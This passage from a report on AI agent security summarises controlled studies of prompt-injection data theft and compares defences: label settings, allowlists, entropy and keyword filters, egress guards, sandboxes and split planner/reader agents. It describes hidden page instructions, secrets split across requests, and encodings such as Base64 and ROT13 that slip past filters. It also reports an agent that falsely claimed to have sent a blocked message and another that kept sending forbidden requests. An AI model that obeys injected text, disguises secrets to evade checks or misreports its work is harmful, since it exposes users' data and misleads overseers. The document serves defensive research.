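| DLP rule for a label | In the Copilot features that the rule covers | Nothing outside Copilot |
| Encryption without EXTRACT | Wherever Copilot checks usage rights | The ability to copy text from the file |
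| Double Key Encryption | Everywhere, because Microsoft can't open the file without the customer's key | Convenience, since the company has to run its own key service |
| Label setting that blocks content analysis | In Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not Teams or Copilot Chat | Text prediction, label recommendations and DLP warnings |

The setting in the last row stops Office programs from sending a file's content to Microsoft for analysis. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that in October Microsoft extended it to every content analysis feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, including for existing labels. Employees may have lost features without their company changing anything. Copilot Chat can still use the file, so the setting is a poor defence against a prompt injection in an email that Copilot Chat retrieves.

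Google Workspace had a comparable control for its Gemini assistant by 2025. An administrator can stop people from downloading, printing or copying a file in Google Drive, and Gemini then doesn't use that file to answer those people. A DLP rule can apply the restriction automatically. As with Microsoft's encryption without the EXTRACT right, the drawback is that people can no longer copy the text themselves. Microsoft's DLP rule for labels instead restricts Copilot without changing the employee's own access.

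How much less useful Copilot becomes depends mostly on which files a company excludes. Maria rarely needs Copilot's help with the alarm code, and her firm could also exclude salary records and passwords without slowing its daily work. The choice is harder for contracts and drawings, which may be just as confidential but are what she most wants Copilot to search, compare and summarise.

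## Controlled tests of egress rules and content inspection

Attacks on real products show that a rule can fail, but they rarely show how much a defence reduces leaks or how much useful work it prevents. Researchers can measure both by running the same attack many times against their own agent and changing one defence at a time. Tests published in 2026 compare model instructions with network limits, and examine whether a filter can recognise a secret in outgoing data.

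### 480 runs with a small model

Lan and colleagues built an agent that fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned and added it to the model's input. The user always asked for a summary. They hid instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text, and put invented private data in the model's input. A server recorded every request that reached the attacker's address, so the researchers did not have to infer leaks from the agent's answers.

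The agent used qwen2.5:7b, an open model small enough to run on the researchers' own machine. The researchers tested each hiding place with and without redirects, and with two ways of sending the data. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of these runs (88%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, like Maria's correct summary, so a filter that checked only the answer would have missed them.

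The 88% applies only to this agent. The test favoured the attacker, because the model's standing instructions described little more than how to call a tool. Lan and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be easier to exploit, since they follow instructions more reliably. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, however, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found no clear link between model size and the attack's success rate. They tried 1,068 variants of a similar attack on each of 28 models. It succeeded 72.4% of the time with Grok 4 and never with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 nano.

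Those variants were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition covered other harmful actions as well as data theft. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 140 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

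### Instructions to the model and limits on the network

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one version of their attack, with the instructions in the body of the page and all the data in one request. They ran it 30 times with each defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the model attempted the request | Runs in which it reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
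| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the model was just as easy to fool and attempted the request in all 30 runs, but ordinary software blocked every attempt. The standing instruction prevented leaks only when the model followed it, which happened in a third of the runs. With so few runs, the true leak rate under that instruction could plausibly be from 49% to 81%, and another model might follow it more or less often.

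The allowlist's zero was guaranteed because Lan and colleagues deliberately put the attacker's server on `evil-collector.net`, which was not one of the four permitted domains. The result would hold for any model, however susceptible to prompt injection, but the test didn't cover an attacker who can receive data at a permitted domain, as happened with Superhuman and Salesforce. The researchers also didn't measure how many legitimate requests the list would have refused.

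The block on suspicious addresses is weaker than its result of zero suggests. It rejected numerical addresses, eight domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal". The attacker's domain ended in `.net`, which was not among the eight, so a word in the path probably triggered the block, and an attacker could choose a different word.

*NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, found a similar gap between instructions and fixed rules. Three models chose unsafe actions in 82.5% of attacks with no defence, 25.6% with safety instructions and 5.0% with a fixed list of permitted actions. The list restricted actions rather than domains. It also appears to have blocked far too much, with an overblocking score of 77.5%.

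### Two content filters

The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret. Both filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries to send out data. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with the keyword filter and to zero with the filter for random-looking text. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text while the filter was active, but they do not describe how the model could have known about the filter. That filter never had a request to block, so the result is not evidence that it works.

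The filter's rule can be checked by arithmetic. It measures Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text uses many different characters about equally often, and blocks values longer than ten characters that score above 4.0 bits per character. The paper's sample key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, has 20 characters. Two of them appear three times each and 14 appear once:

```
Two characters, three times each   2 × 3/20 × log2(20/3)  = 0.82
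Fourteen characters, once each     14 × 1/20 × log2(20)   = 3.03
Entropy                                                   = 3.85 bits
```

The filter would therefore have let the whole key through. It could never stop a card number either, because text containing only digits scores at most 3.3 bits. Lowering the threshold would catch more secrets, but also more of the long codes in ordinary web addresses.

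### A secret in four pieces

In half of the 480 runs, the hidden instructions told the model to split the data into four pieces and send each in a separate request, for the attacker's server to reassemble. Lan and colleagues call this sharded exfiltration. An attacker could split Maria's alarm code into 73, 91 and 14, and each piece would look like a page number.

Splitting made the attack less reliable because the model had to keep track of several steps. The agent contacted the server in 185 of the 240 sharded runs, compared with 238 of the 240 single-request runs. But the share of runs in which the first request visibly contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%, which makes the theft harder to detect for software that judges each request separately.

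Lan and colleagues did not test their two filters against sharded attacks, but the filters' rules suggest such attacks would have got through. A four-character piece is too short for the entropy filter to examine, and the keyword filter misses the word "secret" if it is split across two requests.

The exact figures are less trustworthy. Lan and colleagues report that 15.8% of runs leaked within the first three requests, but that 26.3% leaked on the first request alone. This is impossible by the paper's own definition, since the first request is one of the first three. They also don't report how often all four pieces arrived, so it is unclear how often the attacker would have obtained the whole secret.

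To catch sharding, a content filter would have to combine the requests from a session and look for a secret spread across them. A domain allowlist does not need to do this, because it blocks every piece sent to an unlisted server.

### The same theft in other words

*The Framing Gap* tests what happens when the attacker changes the wording of the instructions, and then the form of the secret. Its agent held an invented access token that it was allowed to send only to one trusted host. The agent read a web page and made one decision, to send data somewhere or to finish. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the token after reading the hostile page but not after reading a harmless version of it. Mock tools recorded the model's requests without sending anything.

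GPT-4o, a model from 2024, resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack in all 200 trials. The experimenters then wrote pages that presented the token as a routine technical value, such as a checksum or a configuration setting. Two of these pages made GPT-4o leak the token in every trial. Five slightly different wordings of the checksum page had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A benchmark that tests only one wording of each attack can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

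A confidentiality rule telling the model to protect the token made little difference to reworded attacks, which succeeded 31.9% of the time with the rule and 38.1% without it. A broader rule against sending the token "in any form" stopped all 120 attacks. When the experimenters removed that phrase but kept the list of forbidden actions, the leak rate rose to 48.8%. A developer could easily make that edit without realising that the protection depended on those words.

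Two defences that try to separate instructions from content also failed. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, reworded attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence, 38.8% when the page arrived through a separate input channel, and 32.5% with SecAlign, a version of the model trained to ignore injected instructions. Repeat runs of the same test could differ by about 13 percentage points, so these figures do not show that the defences made the attacks more successful. SecAlign's training did not extend to the reworded attacks, but it stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, which suggests that the experimenters had set it up correctly.

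### A filter that knew the secret

The experimenters also built an egress guard, a program that blocked any outgoing message containing the token unless it was going to the trusted host. This was easier than what most DLP software has to do, because the guard had the exact string to search for.

The first version searched for the token as written. When hostile pages asked GPT-4o to disguise the token, for example by reversing it or encoding it in Base64, half of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 56.7% without a guard. The second version removed separators and undid the expected encodings before searching each message. It stopped all 120 attacks that disguised the token in those ways.

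The experimenters then tried ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. They had not prepared the guard for it, and the token got out in all 20 trials. Adding ROT13 to the guard would take a few lines of code, but an attacker could switch to another encoding just as easily. The attacker is limited only to encodings the model can produce, and GPT-4o reliably produced five of the six the experimenters asked for. More capable models can probably produce many more.

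### Defences that don't have to recognise the secret

Two defences, one of them an allowlist of destinations, closed the gap without examining the outgoing data. As in the test by Lan and colleagues, the allowlist's success follows from the test's design, because an attack counted as a leak only if the token went to an untrusted host or appeared in the reply.

The other defence split the agent into a planner, which held the token and chose which tools to use but never received the web page, and a reader, which summarised the page without access to the token. The reader therefore lacked private data, one of the three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. Hidden instructions in the page could corrupt the summary but could not reach the planner. None of 210 attacks succeeded, although the paper separately mentions one slip by the planner in 100 trials.

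The split agent wrote acceptable summaries of nine out of ten harmless pages. But summarising is an easy case, because the planner can decide what to do without knowing what the page contains. If Maria asked her assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requested, the planner would need some information from that email. The experimenters expect the split agent to lose more usefulness on such tasks.

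### Secrets sent to a permitted address

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested the case that the other allowlist tests left out. Their coding agent sometimes had to send a status report to an approved service, and hidden instructions told it to send a secret to the same service. In some configurations the agent ran in a sandbox without network access, and a program outside the sandbox delivered requests to approved destinations on its behalf. In their larger set of tests, the results were:

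| Controls | Attack runs that leaked the secret, out of 36 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 24 |
| Destination rule | 4 | 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 | 12 |
| Sandbox with outside delivery | 4 | 24 |
| The same, plus a check for lines from secret files | 2 | 24 |

Without controls, two of the six leaks went to an unapproved address and four to the approved one. The destination rule blocked the two leaks to the unapproved address but not the other four. Closing the network stopped every leak, but all 12 ordinary tasks that needed the network also failed. Outside delivery restored those tasks but also the four leaks, because the tasks and the leaks used the same permitted route.

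The check in the last row refused any message that contained a complete line from a secret file. The model got past it by sending the unencoded secret value without the label in front of it. In separate tests, Base64 encoding got past the same check. SafeAgents, a security program with 131 loaded checks, also twice let through a Base64-encoded copy of the whole secret file.

Singh and Srinivasa had more success with a rule that allowed the agent to send only a fixed status message. The first version blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because the model had written a line break in an unexpected notation. Each time the rule blocked a message, the agent wrongly reported that it had sent it. A second version accepted several notations, let both legitimate reports through and still blocked both attacks. This kind of rule suits a status report but not a summary of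 Maria's mail, which has no fixed wording to check against.

These tests used one locally run Gemma model and a few prewritten attacks, each repeated only twice. They show that a destination rule can let a secret through, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, so the test did not depend on the model's judgement. Of 74 attacks, which included file tampering as well as data theft, 66 succeeded against a list of permitted tools. Adding a command sandbox like those in current products reduced this to 56. Commey's own design, in which a separate program checks the actual file, program or address behind each request, let two succeed and held 14 for a person to review. In both successful attacks, the agent encoded a secret in traffic to a permitted address, although the software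 scanned that traffic for common kinds of keys and passwords. The design completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows.

### Current coding agents

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared written rules with an enforced block on more recent agents: Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri put the rules in a project file for the agents to read, as developers often do, and also built a gate, a filter that refused requests to forbidden addresses on a mock service. The agents' permission prompts were off.

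In one part of the test, the project contained an instruction for the agent to send its access token to a forbidden address. Agents could read the instruction in 24 of the runs with the gate. In three of these, all using OpenCode, the agent tried to contact the address, and the gate blocked it each time. In the 15 runs without the gate, the agent sent the token twice, once in a Codex run. These agents resisted far more often than qwen2.5:7b, but two in 15 is still high for software that a developer may run many times a day.

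The test doesn't show whether the written rules helped, because a scripting error left the rules file out of Dhuri's runs without the gate, and there were too few attempts to compare. The file did lower Codex's score on Dhuri's hidden tests of its code from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex applied a rule about repeated requests to tasks that didn't require it. The other agents tested interpreted the rule differently and lost less than 2.5 points.

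### The cost of a real allowlist

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much security limits reduce an agent's usefulness. They tested 12 models from 2026 on 89 programming tasks, three times each. Their strictest policy combined an allowlist of 205 domains, adapted from the web version of Claude Code, with read-only system folders and a ban on administrator rights. It lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%, and made seven tasks impossible.

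Davidovich and colleagues did not test the allowlist alone, but they did test an intermediate policy that only removed administrator rights. Their detailed figures for two models suggest that this caused most of the lost success:

| Model | No limits | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5, tasks passed | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
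| Grok 4.5, cost of all 89 tasks | $46 | $82 | $123 |

Adding the allowlist and the other limits lowered Luna's score by another 2.7 points, while Grok's score rose slightly, which may be chance. This comparison could understate the allowlist's effect, because a task that already failed without administrator rights can't fail again for lack of a network connection. The extra limits also made Grok's work much more expensive.

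The agents did not know about the limits in advance and saw them as ordinary errors. They often kept working until time ran out or finished with a wrong solution, when stopping early would have taken less effort. A clearer refusal might save some of that effort, but it doesn't always make an agent stop. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests to a gate even though every reply identified the gate.
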